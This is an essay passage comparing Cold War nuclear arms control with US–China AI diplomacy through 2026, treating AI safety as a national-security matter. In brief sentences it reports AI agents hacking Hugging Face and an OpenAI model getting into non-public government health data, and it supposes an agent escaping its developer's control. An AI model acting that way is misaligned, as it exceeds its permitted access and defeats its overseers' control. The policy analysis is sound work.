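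Nyman (2023) argues in *Towards a global security studies* that securitization theory relies on a narrow concept of security drawn from European and American experience, which is a reason to doubt that it applies to China unchanged. She read 140 key Chinese texts from 1926 to 2022 and found two lasting differences from Western ideas of security. Chinese leaders want to protect the party-state rather than just the state, and they do not think that threats come mainly from abroad.

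If Nyman is right, Chinese officials who treat AI as a security matter may focus first on their own companies and citizens. Most of the measures since 2023 fit this description. They require companies to register models, filter content and prepare for incidents, which would make sense even without a foreign enemy. In that respect, they are closer to risk logic than to threat logic.

Treating AI safety as a security issue can still do harm in China. MERICS argues that constant alertness to threats has led officials to put ideology before pragmatism. Political security also keeps its special status, so the consequences could be severe if officials decided a model threatened the Party's rule. The white paper accuses "anti-China forces in the West" of trying to encircle the country, and officials could easily connect a danger from an American model with that story. The state security minister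 came fairly close to doing so when warning about Mythos.

American framing of AI safety as a national security issue could affect how Chinese officials apply their own doctrine, though it did not create that doctrine. The 2024 resolution puts AI safety in its paragraph on public safety, and two paragraphs later it calls for stronger measures against foreign sanctions and interference. The more AI safety looks like a reason for American restrictions, the more likely Chinese officials are to treat it as part of the problem of foreign sanctions and interference.

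## How security thinking reduced nuclear risk in the Cold War

Between 1963 and the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their capitals, stopped testing nuclear weapons above ground, agreed on rules for their warships and limited some of their missiles. Officials on both sides defended these steps as making their own country safer. This is the best historical evidence for defenders of the national-security framing, because it shows that bitter rivals can reduce a shared danger while each mainly pursues its own security.

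### The failure of international control in 1946

The first attempt was much more ambitious. In January 1946 the US secretary of state appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to draft a policy for international control of atomic energy. Consultants under David Lilienthal, a former head of a large public power company, wrote most of the plan, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was the leading scientist among them.

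The consultants believed that inspections alone could not enforce a ban. Under their plan, a new UN body called the Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous work. It would also spread its plants among several countries so that no state would gain too much if the system broke down (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). The authority would do its own research because an agency that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the plan.

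Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946, toughened its terms. He wanted swift punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto. The Soviet Union would have to open its territory to a survey of its raw materials at the start, while the United States would keep its bombs until a late stage. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect. The veto would remain, and countries would punish violators under their own laws.

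The American and Soviet plans each required the other side to take the first big risk. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended it. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for it to fail, including growing mistrust and conflicts of interest around the world. They find that by the middle of the year, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

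Both sides had spoken in humanity's name. Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose between "the quick and the dead", and Gromyko's draft called violations a crime against humanity. Sears, who classed this case as a failure, blamed the national fears behind such language. But the language also did not settle who would disarm or open up first.

### Why enemies might cooperate

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin proposed a more modest basis for agreement. They assumed the two powers would stay enemies and keep their weapons. But both would lose from a war neither wanted, so each had a selfish reason to help prevent one. Schelling (2005), in an essay first published in 1960, called such cooperation "military collaboration with potential enemies".

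Cold War strategists worried most about surprise attack. Suppose a leader expects to lose 100 units if the enemy strikes first, 50 if he strikes first, and nothing if both hold back. If p is the probability that the enemy will strike, his expected loss from waiting is 100p, which exceeds the 50 he would lose by attacking once p is above one half. The enemy can make the same calculation, and each side's preparations raise the other's estimate of p, so two governments that both prefer peace could go to war because each fears the other will strike first.

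If both sides put missiles in submarines, which a first strike can't destroy, striking first no longer reduces the damage a side suffers. It then loses 100 even if it strikes first, so waiting is never worse. The numbers are made up, but the example illustrates why each side could benefit when the other's weapons became harder to destroy.

Jervis argues in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that this standard reasoning leaves out how a government expects to fare if peace lasts. If the leader in the example expects to lose 30 units without a war because his rival is gaining on him, his expected loss from waiting is 100p + 30(1 − p). Attacking then looks better once p passes about 0.29. Warnings that a rival's lead in AI would mean permanent subjugation could lower the threshold in the same way.

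Schelling and Halperin's book presented arms control as part of good military policy. This mattered politically because, as Jervis recalls, anyone who claimed to share interests with Moscow in the late 1950s risked looking "soft on Communism". The book reached many members of the incoming Kennedy administration within weeks of the inauguration.

### The hotline and the test ban

Diplomats had discussed an emergency link between Washington and Moscow since 1954, but PNND, a network of legislators who work on disarmament, credits the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 with finally persuading the two governments to create one. During the crisis, one long message from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took nearly 12 hours to reach Kennedy in readable form. The two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963. Kennedy (1963) called it a first step to reduce the risk of war "by accident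 or miscalculation".

The hotline was a pair of telegraph circuits, one by cable and one by radio, with no telephone. Each government maintained the equipment on its own territory. According to FAS's *Hotline*, the United States thought the line should generally be kept for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy. The agreement needed no inspectors, because each side could send test messages to check that the line worked.

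Leaders first used the hotline between Washington and Moscow in a crisis during the Six-Day War of 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were only going to investigate. The two governments added satellite circuits under a 1971 agreement and improved the link again in the 1980s.

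In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Cuban missile crisis had made Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to negotiate, but they were also under pressure over radioactive fallout. In 1954 an American test had contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and scientists later found radioactive strontium in children's teeth.

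The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests because they were hard to verify. Each side could detect most tests above ground from a distance, for instance by collecting radioactive debris. But small underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the American and Soviet governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The three signatories stopped testing in the open air, which greatly reduced fallout. They continued testing underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

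### Accidents and collisions

Two crashes helped bring about the next agreement. In 1966 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs broke up over Palomares, Spain, and two of the bombs scattered plutonium when their conventional explosives went off. Two years later another bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, but an accidental explosion during a crisis might have looked like the start of an attack.

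During the talks on limiting missiles, the two governments negotiated an agreement on accidents, which they signed in September 1971. Each promised to maintain safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its weapons. They agreed to tell each other at once about any accident that might lead to a nuclear explosion and a risk of war, and about unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems. Each would also give notice of missile tests that would go beyond its own territory towards the other's.

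The agreement had no inspections, and each government decided for itself which safeguards it needed. Its effect is hard to measure because success would mean that a misunderstanding never happened. The agreement also depended on officials choosing to speak up. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported several American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and the agreement is not known to have influenced his decision.

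The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 has a clearer record of reducing risk. American and Soviet ships had been following and harassing one another for years, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The two navies agreed to stay out of each other's formations, use common signals, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other's ships.

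Naval officers ran the agreement themselves, exchanging information after incidents and meeting every year to review them. They didn't need inspectors, since both crews had usually seen what happened. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the meetings continued through some of the worst years of US–Soviet relations in the 1980s. But the rules couldn't stop deliberate confrontation. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed their right to be there.

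### The missile treaties of 1972

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements on missiles in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two missile-defence sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The other agreement, the first result of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

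The reasoning about surprise attack explains why a treaty would limit defences. A country with good defences might hope to strike first and then shoot down the few missiles its enemy had left. The enemy would want many more missiles, and would have more reason to use them early in a crisis. Both governments also worried about the cost of building defences that the other side could overwhelm more cheaply.

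Each side used satellites to check the other's compliance, counting missile silos and submarines under construction. The two governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide the weapons from them. A joint commission handled complaints.

The treaties probably prevented a large competition in missile defences, but they moved much of the race elsewhere. They limited launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry, and the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) describes a more expensive and arguably more dangerous race in accuracy, stealth and speed. The Soviet Union deployed a new mobile missile, the SS-20, against Western Europe, and NATO deployed new missiles in response.

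Gavin also doubts that the theory of stability explains the treaties. Declassified records show that Nixon wanted nuclear superiority and did not accept the theory's main ideas. Leaders can evidently sign a useful agreement for reasons quite different from its designers'.

### Locks on warheads, and when rivals share them

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. American officials wanted such locks after members of Congress visited NATO bases in 1960 and found allied aircraft carrying American bombs, in one case with a single American sentry on guard. In 1962, Kennedy ordered PALs for nuclear weapons in Europe. The early locks were fairly simple, but later electronic ones could disable a weapon after too many wrong codes.

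A Soviet weapon without a lock also endangered Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel and a friend of Schelling's, described the American locks in a public speech so that Soviet officials would learn of the idea. It is unclear how much the speech influenced the locks the Soviet Union later built.

*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines when states help rivals in this way by comparing American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to Hatz's summary, Ding argues that such help depends largely on how complex the technology is and how far the two sides trust each other. An official can explain a simple safeguard in a speech, but a complex one requires engineers from both countries to work together for a long time, and each side risks exposing sensitive details of its weapons.

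After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian weapons scientists worked closely together on the safety and security of warheads and nuclear material. American and Chinese laboratories also began exchanges in the 1990s, but the Clinton administration declined a Chinese request for help with permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a warhead. The exchanges ended after a 1999 congressional report accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The United States still had an interest in China's nuclear safety, but its fear of helping a rival was stronger.

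Ding argues that some of the similar locks proposed for AI could be hard to share. A short list of precautions for storing model weights would be easy to share, but software that keeps a frontier model under control might work only if engineers adapted it to the model's design, which neither American nor Chinese companies would want to reveal.

### Paying a former enemy to disarm

In August 1991 hardliners tried to overthrow the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and by the end of the year the country had broken up, leaving its nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. After decades of worrying about Soviet strength, American officials now had to worry about unpaid guards and missing warheads.

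Congress at first resisted giving aid to the Soviet Union. In November 1991 Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin withdrew a plan to spend $1 billion of the defence budget on it because the idea was unpopular with voters. Later that month Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar proposed a smaller plan to secure and destroy Soviet weapons, which they presented as an investment in American defence. The Senate approved it by 86 to 8, and Congress provided up to $400 million.

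The programme paid for equipment and contractors to dismantle missiles, bombers and submarines, and for safer railway cars and containers for moving warheads. American officials could audit the spending and examine the equipment. By the end of 1996 the three other republics had sent all their warheads to Russia. The programme had helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads by 2013, when Russia let the original agreement lapse.

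Nunn–Lugar is probably the best example in favor of the national-security framing. Within a few weeks, aid to the Soviet Union went from politically impossible to overwhelmingly popular. Besides being framed differently, the new plan was cheaper and no longer included general humanitarian aid. The Soviet Union was also about to dissolve, so Nunn and Lugar did not have to persuade their colleagues to help a rival at the height of its power.

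### How much credit security thinking deserves

Most of these agreements came from fear of an unwanted war, a danger created partly by fear of the enemy. Kennedy, whose government set up the hotline, had campaigned in 1960 on the supposed missile gap. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling himself advised Kennedy to plan that any use of nuclear weapons would be to send a message rather than to destroy military targets. Gavin quotes the defence official Paul Nitze, who thought this could lead to an exchange of three weapons, then six, then twelve, and called it "a mug's game".

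For AI, this distinction matters more than whether officials use the word "security". A warning that either country's AI agents might accidentally damage the other's power grid resembles the argument for the hotline, while a warning that China must not get ahead resembles claims of a missile gap. The Cold War record supports the first kind of framing much better than the second, although American politicians used both, often in the same speeches.

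The agreements did not stop the arms race. The world's stockpile roughly doubled after 1963, to a peak of about 70,000 weapons in 1986. This was consistent with Schelling's theory, since his 1961 article *The Future of Arms Control* accepts that arms control might not reduce the level of armaments. A hotline can make war less likely even while arsenals grow, but the larger arsenals would have made any war far worse, so it is hard to say whether the total danger fell.

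Security thinking also took years to produce much agreement. Soviet and American leaders had feared nuclear war since at least the early 1950s, but they set up the hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis, and their navies negotiated only after repeated collisions. A similar delay with AI could be very harmful if the first serious accident were also the worst.

Scientists and protesters also helped make agreement possible. From 1957, scientists from both blocs met at the Pugwash conferences, where they could discuss test detection and missile defences more freely than diplomats could. Protesters kept fallout on the political agenda before the test ban, and in the 1980s large movements in Western Europe and the United States demanded an end to the nuclear build-up. Many of these scientists and protesters spoke about humanity or their children's health rather than the security of one state,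 so national-security framing alone doesn't explain the successes.

Jervis gives most of the credit for later successes to political change inside the Soviet Union. In 1987 Gorbachev and President Reagan agreed to abolish all their land-based intermediate-range missiles and let inspectors watch the destruction. Earlier Soviet leaders would almost certainly have refused. Gavin likewise argues that political settlement came before arms control. By 1963 the two powers had reached an unspoken bargain in Europe, in which the United States kept West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union stopped pressing its demands on West Berlin. Washington and Beijing have no comparable settlement over Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips.

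### What made agreement possible, and how AI compares

The agreements differed in how much verification and trust they needed, but they share several conditions that AI meets only in part.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible capabilities | Satellites and other sensors could detect missile silos and most tests | Large data centres are visible, but the abilities of the models inside are not |
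| Few actors | Two governments held nearly all the weapons | Two countries lead, but several companies in each build advanced models |
| State ownership | Governments owned the weapons and gave the orders | Private companies own most frontier models |
| Recognised mutual vulnerability | Each side knew that the other could destroy it | Both governments acknowledge serious dangers but disagree about their nature |

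The difficulty of seeing what a country has built is a problem mainly for agreements that limit what it may build. Hatz reviews proposals to monitor chips much as inspectors monitor uranium, and cites a study in which Mauricio Baker argues that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if governments developed the methods in advance. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation, and anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. Counting chips also doesn't show whether they are used for civilian or military work.

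To get round this last problem, Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. The cartel would make military AI systems easy to tell apart from civilian ones, for example through separate hardware or watermarks that others could verify. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep their access to markets. Like the naval agreement, this would make behaviour easier to interpret without reducing anyone's forces. It would be much harder to apply to a general-purpose model that soldiers and civilians both use.

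The number of actors is less of an obstacle than it may appear, at least for the most advanced models, because few companies can afford to train them and the US and Chinese governments have authority over nearly all of those companies. A US–China agreement could limit future releases of open-weight models but could not recall those already in circulation.

Private ownership affects even the simplest measures. A naval officer who rammed a Soviet ship answered to his own government, which could order him to stop. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a private company controlled them and had the best information about what they had done. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in 2026 can carry only what each government knows, so it will work badly unless companies are required to report such events quickly. The companies that signed the White House Accord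 have promised to do so, but their commitment is voluntary.

Mutual vulnerability is the most important condition and the hardest to judge. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They say the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other. They think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean.

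Nuclear weapons also had a natural stopping point that AI may lack. Once a country could be sure of retaliating after any attack, more warheads added little to its safety. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious equivalent for AI, where each improvement may bring further economic and military advantages. If leaders believe there is always more to gain, they will be much less willing to accept limits on AI capabilities than the Soviet and American governments were to accept limits on launchers.

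Accidents are a more promising area for cooperation. The US and China could both benefit from prompt warnings about an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control, even if they disagree about superintelligence and don't trust each other very much. An agreement to share such warnings would resemble the 1963 and 1971 agreements, which needed little or no verification.

A crisis hotline is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that it said was spying, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Some Chinese analysts have long argued that hotlines encourage the United States to take risks close to China, much as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. After the Cuban missile crisis, American and Soviet leaders stopped seeing their own link that way, because the crisis had badly frightened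 both.

Limits on training or deploying powerful models would be closer to the missile treaties of 1972, and would need a reliable way to detect cheating. Those treaties relied on satellites that both countries had built to spy on each other. The first successful American spy satellite returned its film in August 1960, nearly twelve years before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaties.

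## US–China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China have kept reaching agreements on AI since 2023, even after American officials began to talk about winning an AI contest with China. Treating AI as a matter of national security has therefore not made cooperation impossible. But most of the agreements can be stated in a sentence or two, and none limits what either country may build.

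### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

In November 2023, Britain held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the EU signed the nonbinding Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and promised to work together to understand the risks. China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, told delegates that all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI. China did not take part the next day, when a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should help test new models.

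Two weeks later President Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. According to the White House, the Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on China's industry and said the United Nations should be the main forum for AI governance. The two governments did not hold another round before Biden left office.

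The two governments had more success at the UN. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use AI. Neither resolution was binding or covered military AI.

The most specific commitment of the Biden years came from a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, the two presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's summary included the same point. The United States had adopted this policy for its own weapons in 2022 and had been pressing China to do the same. Neither country gave up anything it is known to have wanted, and neither can check whether the other is complying without inspecting its nuclear command system.

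### The pause in 2025

The two governments held no formal talks on AI in 2025. At a summit in Paris that February, China signed a joint statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined to sign. JD Vance, the American vice president, told delegates that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. In July, three days after Trump published his AI Action Plan, China's premier proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

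American rhetoric about an AI race intensified in 2025 and the talks stopped, as critics of the national-security framing would expect. But the talks had already stalled after Geneva, and 2025 also brought a new American president and a trade war, with US tariffs on Chinese goods briefly passing 100 percent. Trump's refusal to sign in Paris wasn't aimed only at China, because most American allies signed the same text.

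Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. A few weeks later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two might meet as many as four times in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Says Trump and Xi May Meet Four Times Next Year* (2025). "We're always going to be rivals," he added, but he thought the two countries could do some things together.

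### Beijing, May 2026

AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Bessent said during the visit that the two delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). James Fearon considers such misuse the primary danger, and each government can want to stop terrorists without trusting the other. But Bessent also called it "of utmost importance" that America keep its lead, and said the lead was why Beijing wanted to talk.

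The leaders agreed to launch talks between their governments, which the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes as the first on AI under Trump. The two governments' published accounts of the summit concentrated on other matters. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* finds that Washington's account emphasized deals, while Beijing's emphasized a doctrine. Both governments used the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but they meant different things by it.

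Some people in Washington doubted that talks would help. Semafor found that even supporters of an AI channel were wary of trusting China, that others thought dialogue could backfire, and that opinion did not divide neatly by party. Bessent, who would lead the American side, said in June that the biggest AI risk for the United States was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

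### Washington, September 2026

Bessent went further before the next round, warning in early September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). On 20 September he met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York to prepare for Xi's state visit. China's official account of the meeting is mostly about trade and ends with one short sentence on AI (reproduced in Zhang, 2026, *China, US have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations on economic, trade issues*).

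Four days later China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI, and said it had taken place within their regular trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The ministry was presumably not counting the Geneva meeting. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents related to national security.

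In public, however, Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his meeting with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts this with Xi, who stood beside Trump hours later and spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

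The two governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed. The American one is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese one appeared in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the main passages of both:

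| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of "SI" | Risks and benefits of "AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
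| Agreement to say "super intelligence" | Included | Not among the eight outcomes |

The two governments' versions are nearly identical in substance, which suggests that negotiators agreed on the wording and each government then changed the name. Both names currently cover the same technology, but if the United States later narrows its legal definition to the most advanced systems, the two countries could disagree about which incidents the channel covers.

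The written texts differ from what officials said about them. Bessent had proposed notification of incidents related to national security, but neither text limits notification to those incidents. He also expected the dialogue to cover pre-release testing of advanced models and human authority over important decisions. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's summary listed neither topic.

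The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The published summary of this agreement does not mention AI, but officers could use a crisis channel if an AI system caused a dangerous encounter. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

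### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to American computing power. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Both remarks come from Xinhua's account of the meeting, carried in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026).

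Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' approaches to AI governance.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the trip's main achievements.

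If both governments meant it, the agreement would go well beyond Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account of the meeting includes only Xi's general remark about human control, with nothing about military decisions. The leaders may have agreed in conversation and left the details for later, or Bessent may have mistaken Xi's general remark for a military commitment. Until Beijing confirms the agreement, it is weak evidence of what China has accepted. "Major" would also need a definition, since most military uses of AI, such as sorting intelligence or guiding a single drone, might not qualify.

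The position also seems inconsistent with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The administration had punished a company for insisting on a human decision before a weapon attacks, and then presented a similar principle as a diplomatic success. These actions are compatible if the administration objected to a supplier setting the rule rather than to the rule itself.

### Whether the dialogue has met and the channel works

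By early December there was no public report that the November dialogue had taken place. On 8 October a reporter asked a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson when it would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and the spokesperson referred the reporter to the responsible department (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). As of 17 November neither government had announced a date. A week later Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a comment piece by Gilad Abiri, still described the meeting as set for that month. Officials may have met quietly, or they may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the dialogue, but neither government has said so.

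There is no sign that the incident channel works yet either. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The two governments have not said who will staff it, which incidents qualify, or what a government should do after it receives a warning.

These gaps matter more than they did for the Cold War hotline, which leaders could use for anything urgent. An AI incident channel is meant to carry warnings about events that officials may not recognise as serious. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government system for health statistics. Neither text makes clear whether Washington should tell Beijing about an accident like that, which harmed neither country but showed what a model could do. According to EconoTimes's summary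 of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Chinese commentators have identified the same problem. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account that the state broadcaster runs, says that negotiators had little time in September and left the specifics for November. It calls on the two sides to define a "major risk" and serious loss of control, and to set rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. Consequences for failing to report would make reporting less of a courtesy and closer to an obligation. Yuyuan Tantian also interviewed Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought his state could build trust with China faster than the federal government.

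Abiri argues that the two governments should go beyond notifying each other of incidents, since notification only helps after something has gone wrong. He suggests that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent similarly wants to exchange good practice on testing before release, though exchanging practices is much weaker than requiring them.

### Why the talks reopened in 2026

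Of the possible reasons for the talks, alarm about AI hacking fits their timing best. Anthropic unveiled Mythos in April 2026, and a month later the US and Chinese delegations discussed how to keep such models from criminals and terrorists. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, and the American side proposed incident notification in September. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributes AI's place at the top of the September agenda to concern about catastrophic risks.

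American companies had also changed their tone. That month Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic, while warning that Chinese companies might pull ahead, and Sam Altman said competitive pressure never justified recklessness (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)). On 23 September both men asked the UN Security Council for shared rules. Amodei wanted governments to start with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify one another's promises, and later build a global alert system.

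Alarm does not seem to be the whole explanation, however, because the talks were led by a treasury secretary and a vice premier responsible for the economy, inside a trade negotiation, rather than by security or cyber officials. Beijing had a clear commercial interest in keeping that negotiation going. According to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, published in May, China hoped to forestall new tariffs and export controls, and Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. Agreeing to an AI dialogue that Washington had proposed let China show goodwill while giving up little.

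Trade bargaining explains who took part in the talks better than why they discussed AI. The two governments had negotiated over trade for much of 2025 without starting an AI dialogue, so something else must have changed by May 2026.

The presidents' preferences probably helped too. Bessent said in November that the two men's relationship now defined relations between their countries (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). Xi went to the airport to greet Trump in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Leaders who meet three or four times a year also need something to announce each time. But Trump's warmth towards Xi cannot explain why they discussed AI, since Trump had said he wanted to leave AI where it was.

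Bessent's explanation that China would talk because America was ahead resembles Anthropic's view that safety talks go best when the American lead is large. The order of events gives his explanation little support. The release of Kimi K3 in July persuaded many people in Washington that the lead had shrunk, yet the September agreement was more specific than the one in May. Bessent could still be right, because America was still ahead.

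### What unofficial dialogues contributed

Throughout this period, American and Chinese scientists and former officials also met in unofficial talks, which diplomats call "track two" because the participants do not negotiate for their governments. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together experts from both countries, some of them retired officials, to discuss military AI. In 2023 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts privately in Geneva, the *Financial Times* reported the following January.

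The International Dialogues on AI Safety have produced the most detailed public proposals. Prominent researchers from both countries, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, began the series in England in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" for AI systems, including bans on copying or improving themselves without human approval and on helping to build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, and in Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that outsiders could verify.

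The incident channel resembles part of what dialogue participants asked for in Venice, and some of the people Yuyuan Tantian consulted about November had attended track-two meetings. Roytburg also notes that Xi's phrase about human control closely matched what Bengio and others had told the Security Council the day before. These links suggest that the dialogues may have influenced officials, but Chinese leaders have wanted AI to be "controllable" since at least 2018. The dialogues also continued through 2025, when the governments were not talking, so they cannot explain the timing on their own. They probably gave officials ideas to use once the officials wanted them.

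The national-security framing threatens these meetings because they depend on visas, on universities' willingness to host the other side, and on scientists' confidence that nobody will accuse them of helping an enemy. Restrictions on Chinese AI researchers could cut off this source of proposals even while the official channel stays open.

### A world body, and Trump's objection to one

OpenAI has suggested something much more ambitious than an incident channel. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued that the world would eventually need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful AI projects. The body would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and test compliance with safety standards. In Chris Lehane's more recent version, the US would use its lead to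 build the system, which could include China.

Lehane's plan shows that a person can want both an American lead and Chinese membership. Beijing might object to a body that America designed while it was ahead, much as Moscow objected to the Baruch Plan. Inspectors would also need access to data centres that each country now tries to hide from the other's spies. The plan would benefit OpenAI, since rules that only rich companies can afford to follow would protect it from smaller rivals.

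China prefers institutions in which developing countries have a large voice. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, one of the 29, told the Security Council in September that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. Chinese officials make the same complaint about chip controls.

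Trump's objection is more basic, because he opposes global rules no matter who writes them. His administration has so far accepted confidence-building measures, such as a hotline or advance notice, which reduce misunderstanding without limiting anyone's weapons. Creating a body with inspectors would require him or a successor to accept much more.

### What the order of events can show

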